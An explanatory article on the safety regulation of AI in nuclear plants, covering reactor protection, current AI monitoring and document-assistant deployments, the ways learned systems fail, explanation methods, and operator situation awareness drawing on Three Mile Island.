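# Safety regulation of AI in nuclear plants and other critical infrastructure

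## Nuclear plant safety and where AI is now used

Safety regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in critical infrastructure consists of the laws, licence conditions and technical standards that govern when and for what purposes operators of power stations, grids, railways, waterworks and similar services may rely on AI. Nuclear power is the main test case. Plants in the United States increasingly adopted AI tools during the 2020s, mostly to monitor equipment, plan fuel and search documents. The machinery that shuts a reactor down still follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. This division exists because of how a reactor works and how it can fail.

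### How a plant keeps a reactor safe

A power reactor makes heat by fission. A uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons, and some of those split further nuclei. Engineers describe this chain reaction with the ratio *k*, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. Power holds steady when *k* is 1, rises when it is above 1, and falls when it is below 1. Operators adjust *k* with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and in many reactors also with boron dissolved in the cooling water. Inserting all the rods into the core stops the chain reaction within seconds.

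A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and go on decaying. This decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown, a little over 1 per cent after an hour and about half a per cent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil off the water around the fuel and eventually melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the electricity supply for cooling, and fuel melted in three of them.

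If cooling fails, physical barriers stand between the radioactive material and the public. Ceramic pellets hold the fuel, sealed metal tubes enclose the pellets, a thick steel vessel and its pipework enclose the tubes, and a containment building of concrete and steel surrounds all of these.

The protection system acts without waiting for a person. It compares measurements such as power, pressure, coolant flow and water level with set limits. When a measurement passes its limit, the system inserts the control rods (called a "trip") or starts emergency cooling. Designers usually split the measurements among separate channels, often four, and require two to agree before a trip, so that one broken sensor can't block a shutdown or cause one.

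A crew of licensed operators runs the plant from the control room around the clock. Written procedures set out which readings the crew must check, in what order, and what to do about each result. After a trip, for example, the crew confirms that the rods are in and that water is reaching the core. If either check fails, the crew works through further steps.

### Defence in depth, safety classes and the licence

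Nuclear plants have several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to a radioactive release. Engineers call this defence in depth. The layers run from sound design and steady operation, through the protection system and emergency cooling, to containment and plans for evacuating people nearby. They must be independent because two layers that share a power supply or contain the same software fault can fail together.

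Regulators classify equipment by how much it matters to these layers. In the United States, safety-related equipment is what a plant relies on to shut down the reactor, keep it safe or limit a release, and it must meet the strictest requirements for design, testing and purchasing. Much of a plant falls outside this class, including most of the turbine and generator side. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 2023 *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* also lists an "important to safety" category alongside the safety-related and non-safety ones. It concludes that the rules for an AI tool will depend heavily on the tool's function and the class of equipment it affects.

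A plant's licensing basis is the set of commitments, analyses and conditions on which its licence rests. The owner must keep the plant within it, and the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civil nuclear plants, must approve some changes in advance. A safety case, the term British regulators prefer, is a documented argument, with evidence, that a plant or system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Both require someone to be able to explain why a piece of equipment will do its job.

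### Fixed automation and learned systems

Nuclear plants have relied on automation from the start. A typical example is the high-pressure trip, which inserts the control rods when pressure rises above a set limit. An engineer can point to the line in the design documents that requires this rule, and a tester can try values on either side of the limit.

To build a learned system, developers choose a mathematical model with adjustable numbers, then run a training procedure that changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit past examples. Nobody writes out the rule that connects an input to an output. *Assessment of Cloud-based Applications Enabling a Scalable Risk-informed Predictive Maintenance Strategy* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines machine learning as improvement through exposure to data without explicitly programmed instructions.

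AI in the nuclear industry ranges from a simple regression that predicts a plant's heat losses from the temperature of its cooling water to a deep network that extracts information from text, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025). An engineer can read the regression's few coefficients, but the IAEA warns that the internal logic of deep networks becomes so hard to follow that they have to be validated through measured performance and other indirect methods.

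In January 2026 the American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* page reported that the NRC had approved an instrumentation and control upgrade at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. Modern protection equipment of this sort is digital, but engineers specify its logic line by line rather than training it on data.

Autonomy, the degree to which a system chooses and takes actions without a person's decision, is separate from learning. The NRC has sketched a scale of AI autonomy, which the IAEA adopts. Level 0 means no AI. At Levels 1 and 2, AI assists or augments a human decision. At Level 3 the machine decides under human supervision, and at Level 4 it decides with no human intervention. The AI tools American plants now use in daily work all appear to be at Level 1 or 2.

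### What plants use at the end of 2026

The broadest claim about adoption comes from *IEEE Spectrum*, which reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces the passage. The products in the article are mainly assistants for searching records and preparing paperwork, and a plant that accepts one does not give it control of any equipment.

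The best-documented use of AI in nuclear plants is in monitoring. In 2022, Blue Wave AI Labs began testing machine-learning tools at Constellation Energy's Peach Bottom and Limerick plants in Pennsylvania. The tools use historical plant data to check and improve readings from sensors inside the core. These sensors drift over time, and if enough of them fail, the reactor must reduce power or shut down. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024), Blue Wave identified sensors at Limerick's second reactor in 2023 that seemed to be out of calibration. Staff took them offline and kept the plant running, and the next calibration confirmed that the readings had been wrong. This is a single success, reported by a department that helped pay for the project, and the department gives no count of missed sensors or false alarms.

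Core and fuel analysis uses similar methods. Blue Wave's tools at the two plants also help engineers estimate how much fuel to buy and plan how to arrange it. A later product, ThermalLimits.ai, forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits, the caps on local power that keep the fuel from overheating. The American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* names Constellation and Southern Nuclear as partners in that work, which won the IAEA network's 2025 prize for AI. The IAEA describes another model, already used to plan core reloads, that predicts moisture carryover, the water droplets that leave a boiling water reactor with the steam. These droplets can damage the turbine and expose workers to more radiation.

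Plants also use AI to sort problem reports. Staff report any problem, from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault, and someone must judge how serious each one is. The IAEA reports that several plants already use algorithms for part of this job. Xcel Energy, which owns nuclear plants in Minnesota, compared its old method of classifying these reports with an AI-informed one in a presentation that Idaho National Laboratory (2025) published. Xcel uses the AI-informed method in its internal audits before NRC inspections.

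Document assistants have spread further than other AI tools in nuclear plants. In November 2024 Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, announced the installation of its Neutron Enterprise software at Diablo Canyon, the utility PG&E's nuclear plant in the same state. The company described this as the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. To search records, the software converts scanned pages into text, then finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. PG&E said it aimed to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM.

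The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) extends the idea to the whole fleet. Atomic Canyon built it for three industry bodies, which chose the company through a competition, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). According to Austin's *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own standards and inspection body, sponsors the project; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) manages it; and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, contributes expertise.

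NIVA became generally available to the bodies' member plants in August 2026, after a six-month pilot that included Constellation, the operator of 21 reactors. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two functions at launch: one answers plain-language questions from NRC guides and industry standards, and the other finds past events at other plants that resemble a current problem. The underlying search engine was trained to recognize nuclear vocabulary using more than 53 million pages of NRC data. A troubleshooting function is meant to help staff plan a response to degraded equipment. Austin scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but in August Atomic Canyon was still aiming for a pilot by the end of the year.

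The accuracy of these assistants is harder to establish. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026) reports that in initial tests of a different EPRI prototype, which answers questions about dismantling old plants, 80 per cent of answers were correct or partly correct. NIVA may do better or worse. Counting partly correct answers is lenient when an engineer will act on the document.

### Trials, plans and announcements

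Many other uses of AI reported in the news are not yet in service. AI-assisted inspection is the closest to being used. An ultrasonic scan of a weld produces a lot of data, nearly all of it unremarkable, and a trained network can mark the regions an expert should examine. The IAEA notes that some of these tools have reached field trials, including ones for inspecting the openings in the top of the reactor vessel. EPRI has a separate troubleshooting chatbot in beta testing that returns a table of evidence for and against each possible cause, with the document and page number.

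The use of AI in training simulators is at an earlier stage. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (6 October 2026) covered an agreement between the AI company Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions. Instructors would describe a scenario in ordinary language and receive automatic summaries of trainees' performance. Nuclearn also wants to use simulator data to develop decision support for operators, which would be more consequential than a training tool. No plant has yet reported using the results of the collaboration.

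The use of AI to control the reactor itself remains experimental. In September 2026, engineers at Purdue University in Indiana adjusted the power of a small research reactor remotely and automatically in real time. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes this as a first for the United States. Automatic control of this kind does not necessarily require machine learning.

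In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a far more ambitious plan, an AI architecture for the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). It has five layers: shared data, models of the physics, control of physical systems, coordination of AI agents, and continuous evolution. The plan covers a plant's whole life, from design to maintenance. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) takes these details from a China Daily report, so the evidence is second-hand. The verification platform it describes is still in development, so ADANES is a plan rather than a current use of AI. The same is true of the vision of AI replacing people in power plants that a United States Department of Energy scientist presented at the IAEA in December 2025, as reported in 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

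### Does any learned system perform a safety-related function?

AI is almost certainly not used for safety-related functions in any operating American power reactor. Oak Ridge's 2023 report found that AI use at plants was focused on non-safety-related applications. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that industry representatives were still asking for regulatory "sandboxes", supervised settings in which to work out the problems of safety-related AI. In *NRC and Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2025, NRC officials Hall and Bales (2025) placed many of the industry's uses in activities that the NRC does not regulate and expected regulated uses "soon". The *IEEE Spectrum* article of October 2026 states that the language models from Nuclearn and NIVA are kept well away from plant operations.

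None of these sources surveys AI use plant by plant. The clearest statement is three years old, and the newest covers only two families of language models. There is even less evidence for other countries. The IAEA's 2025 description of pilot projects and limited deployment makes safety-related use there unlikely but does not rule it out.

Commercial incentives also favor starting with non-safety equipment. Walker and colleagues observe that tools for such equipment will probably need little or no regulatory approval. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) reports that Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term.

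A tool's safety class does not determine how much it can affect safety. The software at Limerick performed no safety-related function, yet staff disconnected core sensors after it flagged them. A program that sorts problem reports can give a serious fault too low a priority. In both cases a person makes the decision, so protection depends on how well that person can judge the software's advice.

### Critical infrastructure and the nuclear case

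United States law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Nuclear reactors qualify, as do electricity, water, transport, communications and hospitals.

Nuclear power is the most closely regulated of these because an accident can force people out of a region for years and a reactor remains dangerous after it is shut down. A company needs a licence to run a reactor. In the United States, the NRC also stations inspectors at each operating plant, licenses the people who operate the reactor and regulates later changes to the design. A water utility, by contrast, can usually install new control software without asking a safety regulator first.

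## How errors arise in learned systems

When conventional protection equipment fails, an engineer can usually find the part responsible. A technician can find a stuck relay by measuring across its contacts. In coded logic, a wrong trip limit is on a particular line of the program, where anyone who reads it can see the mistake. Before installation, designers also work out what would happen if each input card, processor or output card failed.

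A learned system can give a wrong answer even when every part of it works as designed. Training sets the numbers the system computes with, so problems in the training examples can cause errors even though the processor does the arithmetic correctly. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) examines networks that read gauges and detect fires from camera images. It concludes that design review is not always feasible for such software because a reviewer can't make sense of the mathematics.

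### Errors that begin in the training data

A model can only reproduce patterns in its training data, and plants have few examples of most faults. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) collected hourly records from 2009 to 2020 on the pumps that send river water to the condensers at the Salem plant in New Jersey. They had 174,413 healthy records, 46,286 from periods when grass and debris had fouled the condenser inlets, and only 417 for failure of a pump's bellmouth (its flared intake). They therefore built their diagnostic model for fouling alone, so it has no output for a failed bellmouth, even when the signs are clear.

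The choice of sensors can also cause errors. Walker and colleagues left out motor vibration because the plant had only recently installed those sensors and the records were short. A fault that first appears as vibration would show up in the model's input data late or not at all.

Someone also has to label each record as healthy or faulty, and the training procedure treats that label as correct. At Salem, the researchers used maintenance orders to estimate when faults occurred. If a fault began days before anyone wrote the order, its early signs may be labeled "healthy", and training then makes the model less likely to detect them. Al Rashdan and colleagues warn that some images in public collections also have false labels, because developers often gather the images automatically without checking them.

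A network can learn the wrong pattern from correctly labeled data. Al Rashdan and colleagues point out that if most training pictures of fires include a firefighter, the network can start to flag firefighters as fire. A test on more pictures from the same collection would not expose the error, because fires and firefighters would appear together there as well. The error would show up only when the network raised a false alarm over a firefighter with no fire present.

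### Changing conditions and drifting sensors

Even a well-trained model can fail when the plant changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a learned system meets in use and those in its training data. A reactor running at reduced power, a hotter summer or a replacement pump can cause it. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that changes in operating conditions can significantly degrade diagnostic models.

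*Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks*, a 2026 paper, used a simulated power grid to measure how much accuracy a fault classifier loses when conditions differ from those in its training. The classifier was trained on a grid without small local generators, such as solar panels, and tested on the same grid with them. With one set of inputs, its accuracy was 81 to 84 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for a model trained on all the scenarios. With a different set, it was 89 to 90 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent. The loss was modest, and a better choice of inputs removed much of it. But the extra errors can't be identified from the output, because the classifier names a fault type in the same form whether or not its training included similar conditions.

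Sensor drift changes a model's inputs even when the plant stays the same. The model processes the drifted readings as if they were accurate and may report a fault in a healthy machine. If engineers later retrain the model on those readings, it may miss a real fault because it now treats the false values as normal.

### Retraining can undo earlier learning

Retraining is the usual response when conditions change, but it can cause a model to make new errors about parts of the plant that have not changed. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, arises because training on new examples adjusts the same parameters that store the old patterns.

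In *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems*, Roy, Talukder and Alam (2026) tested how training a network on new equipment affects its performance on equipment it learned earlier. They trained a small network to detect cyberattacks on a boiler, then on a turbine and finally on a water-treatment unit. The data came from a test rig that links all three to a simulator of power generation but has no reactor. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real, and a perfect score is 1. The network's score on the boiler fell from 1.000 to 0.821, although the boiler and its sensors had not changed.

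Mixing 500 stored examples from each earlier task into the new training kept the boiler score at 0.982, but made the water treatment score 0.897 instead of 1.000. Training one network on all three units at once gave an average score of 0.786, lower than any of the step-by-step methods.

Retraining a model can change its results even without new data. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's adjustable numbers, and Al Rashdan and colleagues note that two training runs by the same person on the same machine give different results. An engineer therefore can't assume that a retrained model will pass the tests the earlier one passed.

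### The NRC's recirculation pump study

NRC researchers built a learned monitoring system to find out what such tools can and can't do (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025, *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*). They took their data from a full-scope training simulator of a boiling water reactor and monitored its two recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core.

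Their system has two parts. An anomaly detector decides whether something is wrong, and a classifier then names the fault. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrower middle section and tries to rebuild it at the other end. The researchers trained it only on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector measures the gap as a mean squared error:

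MSE = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Here *x*ᵢ is a measured value, *x̂*ᵢ is the rebuilt value and *N* is the number of values compared. The detector raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold.

Both models use seven inputs: reactor power and, for each pump, the flow, the upper seal pressure and the lower seal pressure. The normal data consist of 14,878 readings taken one second apart over a little more than four hours, all at steady full power.

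The classifier chooses among six malfunctions: a runaway pump, an upper seal failure or a lower seal failure, in either pump. For each malfunction the team ran 500 one-minute simulations, with severity rising from 0.1 to 50 per cent in steps of 0.1. The network's last layer turns six raw scores *z* into six probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ)

The classifier's six outputs always add up to 1, and the largest determines the label. It has no option for "normal" or "something else", so it assigns one of the six malfunctions whatever the readings are. It therefore runs only after the detector has raised an alarm.

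The classifier reached 99.92 per cent accuracy after training. The researchers then tested both models together on 27 simulated hours of operation, with malfunctions that varied in type, timing and severity. They first set the alarm threshold at the largest error from the training data, but random variation in normal readings set off false alarms, so they doubled it. The system then detected and correctly identified the malfunction in all 27 tests. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, with a 5th percentile of 2.1 seconds and a 95th of 42.5. With a higher threshold, however, the system may miss small faults, because they produce small errors.

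The tests were also fairly easy. Their data came from the same simulator as the training data, the malfunctions began instantly, and every severity was one of the 500 already simulated for each fault. Villarreal and colleagues call these data ideal and say that performance on a real plant is unknown.

The next test used a malfunction outside the original six, a tube leak in a heat exchanger, which the detector could not distinguish from normal operation. The leak changed the seven inputs too little, so the autoencoder reconstructed the readings about as well as usual and the reconstruction error did not trigger an alarm. Without an alarm, the combined system would never have run its classifier.

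The team also trained a new classifier on all seven malfunctions, using the same seven inputs. It did worse than the original, and adding the leak also disrupted its classification of the first six faults. Villarreal and colleagues suggest that the inputs did not capture the plant's response to the leak. The leak's readings probably resembled those of very mild seal failures, so the classifier would have had to learn different labels for nearly identical patterns, blurring previously clear boundaries. The team reports no accuracy figure for this version, so the size of the loss is unknown.

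The error came from a decision made before training, not from a defect in either network. The simulator had recorded 46 parameters during normal operation, and the researchers had used expert judgement to pick seven of them with six particular faults in mind. One of the other 39 might have shown the leak. The researchers warn that in a working plant, a gap like this could lead staff to miss a necessary repair or make an unnecessary one.

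### Invented statements by language models

The document assistants described earlier fail differently. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from patterns in its training data. This procedure doesn't check the text against a drawing or a regulation, so a model that lacks a fact can produce a plausible guess, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) found that a small general-purpose model expanded BWR (boiling water reactor) as "Bushel-Wall Reactor".

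*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. The best model answered about 79 per cent correctly. On questions that required a calculation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72 per cent, even though any answer within 15 per cent of the correct value counted. The models had to answer without showing any working, which probably lowered their scores, and stronger models have appeared since.

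In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested an open model with 31 billion parameters on a real examination with a pass mark of 80 per cent. They chose a model small enough to run on one workstation because utilities often can't send plant documents to an outside company. Unaided, it answered 51.94 per cent of questions correctly and passed none of the 14 exam papers. Retrieving relevant handbook passages for the model, the same general method that plant assistants use, raised the score to 65 per cent at best. With both retrieval and further training on about 3,600 practice questions, the model scored 79.77 per cent and passed eight papers.

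The examination covers only general principles, not plant-specific rules or emergency procedures. A wrong multiple-choice answer is also not always a fabrication. The retrieval result is still relevant to the tools now used in plants, because it shows that a model can answer wrongly even when given reference material.

### What explanation methods show

An explanation method is meant to show why a learned system gave a particular output. The most widely used kind, feature attribution, estimates each input's share of the contribution to that output. One version, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory. It compares the model's output with and without each input, across many combinations of the other inputs, and averages the differences. The shares add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output. For a pump alarm, SHAP might attribute most of that difference to the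 lower seal pressure.

*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which researchers falsified some reactor signals and examined the SHAP values, which estimate how much each signal contributes to the model's error. The contributions were negative for falsified signals and near zero for untouched ones. In three of the datasets, the pattern linked the other false signals to false neutron counts. An analyst still has to interpret the pattern, because detecting an anomaly does not by itself prove that someone tampered with the data. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a similar module in Purdue University's digital twin, a software model that runs alongside its research reactor.

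The shares of responsibility may not match what the model computes. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) checks them for fidelity, which is how closely they add up to the model's output, and stability, which is how little they move when the input changes slightly. The shares were stable for the fault detection models but highly sensitive to small changes for a neural network that modelled energy. High fidelity is only weak evidence that the shares match the model's computation, because many different sets of shares have the same total.

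A stronger test is to change part of the model and observe what happens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 internal features of a language model. The correlation between SHAP's ranking of the features and the ranking by their real effect was 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. SHAP also showed no significant agreement with the interventions on whether a feature pushed the output up or down. SHAP may give better results on models that monitor pumps, but an investigator should treat its rankings as leads to check.

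Attribution also can't identify a missing input, however accurately it is calculated, because it divides responsibility only among the inputs a model has. Applied to the NRC's detector during the tube leak, it could have ranked the seven inputs but could not have shown that an eighth was missing. The scores and plots are also designed for developers, as *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) observes, so they are less useful to operators.

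Comparing sensor readings with physics gives a more direct explanation. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a test of this approach on a liquid sodium loop at Argonne National Laboratory. The tool tested, PRO-AID, contains equations that the readings must satisfy when everything works. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat leaving the hot side should match the heat entering the cold side. The difference between the two sides of an equation is its residual. A residual clearly different from zero means that at least one sensor or component in that equation has a fault.

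Operators of the loop added a false 10 °C to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, five residuals became active. Only a fault in that sensor would activate this set, so PRO-AID could identify the sensor as the cause. An engineer can repeat each step by hand. However, the experiment covered only one fault, and the researchers had built the equations for that loop. They used a language model to put the diagnosis into words and constrained its output to limit invented statements.

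The most ambitious approach is to inspect the network's internal parts. Lee trained a language model with about a billion parameters on questions and answers from official documents about boiling water reactors, then looked for the neurons (the network's basic computing units) whose activity had changed most. Lee picked six in one late layer and silenced them by setting their outputs to zero. Lee scored the model's answers with BLEU, which rates how closely the wording matches a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had raised the average score from 0.027 to 0.150, and silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139. For most of the six, silencing that neuron alone had no significant effect.

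Lee concludes that the expertise lies in a circuit of neurons acting together and proposes monitoring such circuits as a route to nuclear-grade assurance. The results support a weaker claim, because the six neurons account for about 9 per cent of the improvement and most of what training changed therefore lies elsewhere. Lee also acknowledges that BLEU measures wording, not truth.

Lee also suggests a role for each neuron, such as "procedural logic", based on how answers changed when it was silenced. These labels are doubtful because, according to *Sparse Transformer* (2026), single neurons in language models typically respond to many unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires an explanation of a model's internal workings to predict the model's behaviour on new examples and hold up under interventions. Lee's silencing experiments are interventions of this kind,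 but the proposed roles would also have to predict which new questions the model gets wrong.

### The case for simpler models

Dave and colleagues argue that physics-based tools explain faults better than purely data-driven ones because the causes and effects are built in. Simple learned models are also relatively easy to interpret. A decision tree, for instance, is a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings, and an engineer can follow the path to a diagnosis.

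Walker and colleagues tested whether this readability reduces accuracy. They trained six types of model to recognize fouling at Salem and varied the ratio of healthy to fouled records in the training data. The table gives the median recall for four of them. Recall is the share of real fouling cases that a model detected. XGBoost combines many decision trees and is about as hard to read as a neural network.

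| Model | Equal numbers | 2 healthy to 1 fouled | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

With balanced data, the decision tree did as well as the neural network, so the engineers would have gained nothing from the harder model. With five healthy records for each fouled one, the tree labelled everything healthy, so its recall was zero and it would be useless for monitoring. Recall ignores false alarms, so it can't show which model would be best to work with.

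Discarding surplus healthy records is an easy remedy when a fault is common, and it worked for fouling. For bellmouth failures, it would leave only 417 healthy records to represent more than a decade of normal operation. Simple models are therefore a strong choice when examples are plentiful and well prepared, but a weaker one for the rare faults that engineers themselves have most trouble recognizing.

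Physics-based models don't need a large library of past faults, but they do need equations for each component and enough sensors to supply the inputs. PRO-AID can calculate some missing measurements from others, but the results are only as accurate as the readings used. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) objects that such models rest on strong assumptions that are usually unrealistic for systems as complex as a nuclear plant. The Argonne result suggests that this objection is too sweeping for a small, well-instrumented loop, though it has more force for a whole plant. A heat or mass balance might have caught the tube leak that the NRC's detector missed, but only with suitable sensors around the heat exchanger.

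Some engineers combine physics models with machine learning. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review, describes a fuel cell monitor in which a physics model estimates quantities that no sensor measures, such as the membrane's water content, and passes them to a neural network. The combination was faster and more accurate than purely data-driven methods, and it worked better in new conditions. An engineer can check the physical estimates against known equations, but the network's step from those estimates to a diagnosis is no easier to trace.

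## How operators notice and understand an error

The AI tools in American plants only advise people, so the last check on a wrong output is usually an operator or an engineer. That person has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether the plant, a sensor or the software is at fault, predict what will happen next, and take over if an automatic system can't handle the problem.

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), by the American engineer Mica Endsley, gives the standard account of the first three steps. Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. A person first perceives the relevant facts, such as a falling pressure, then understands what they mean together (water is escaping somewhere), and finally projects what will happen next (the fuel will be uncovered unless someone stops the leak). The second and third levels depend on a mental model,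 the person's working idea of how the parts of the plant affect one another. Operators can't look into a running reactor, so they infer its state from gauges. An operator with the wrong model can read every gauge correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that feed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it.

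During the Three Mile Island accident, a light on the control panel went out, indicating that the valve was closed. The light showed only whether the valve was being powered to open, so it went out when the control system cut that power, whether or not the valve closed. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, alarms rang and warning lights flashed, but the crew did not realize that the plant was losing coolant.

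The crew also misjudged how much water was in the reactor. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. Operators used the pressurizer level as a substitute, assuming that the core was covered if the pressurizer had water in it. That assumption fails when there is a hole at the top of the pressurizer, because steam forming in the rest of the cooling system pushes water up towards the hole. The pressurizer level can then be high while the vessel empties.

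The crew then acted on what they believed. Emergency cooling water seemed about to fill the pressurizer, which would have left no steam to absorb changes in pressure, so they reduced the flow. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate because the pressure was so low. The water level in the vessel dropped and part of the core melted. The radioactive release was small. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

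Other instrument readings contradicted the light. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the pipe downstream of the valve was unusually hot, as it would be with steam flowing through it. The operators discounted this because the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident and the pipe was often hot. No one closed the backup valve in the same line for more than two hours. A machine-learning monitor that used the light's signal as an input would have received the same false information.

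The NRC's response covered both what operators could see and what they understood. It called for a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed. It also required plants to review the design of their control rooms, a task whose stated aim, in the NRC's *Task I.D*, was to help operators prevent accidents or cope with them by improving their information. Plants had to add a safety parameter display as well, which brings the essentials together so that a crew doesn't have to collect them from dozens of gauges. An NRC review of one plant's display lists the five functions it had to cover:

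- control of the chain reaction
- cooling of the core and removal of its heat
- integrity of the cooling system
- control of radioactivity
- conditions in the containment

That plant displayed the five functions across two screens. Each screen also had status boxes for the functions on the other, so the crew could still see the status of all five if one screen failed.

*Novices as models of expert operators* reports that the NRC also amended its regulations to require every plant owner to have a simulator for licensing tests and for the regular retraining of licensed operators. Crews can now practise responding to a stuck valve, including one with a misleading indicator, before they face one in the plant.

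### Noticing a deviation

Four years after the accident, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why crews of highly automated plants might find such events harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied process industries, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automation and stepping in when it fails. The operator's contribution may therefore become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

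People are bad at monitoring for long periods. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without taking them in. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarm system stops working.

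Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank leaks and a controller opens the supply valve a little further each hour to keep the level steady. The level gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be large. Bainbridge argues that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but learned systems often don't. The NRC's experimental pump monitor treated a heat exchanger leak as normal operation, so a crew relying on it would have seen nothing unusual.

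A plant also cannot give the monitoring job to someone unskilled. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's point that such a person would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Take a detector that catches 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of healthy cases, and suppose that a fault is present in 1 case in 1,000. In 100,000 cases the results are:

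| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, about 9 per cent. The formula, Bayes' rule, gives the same answer:

P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

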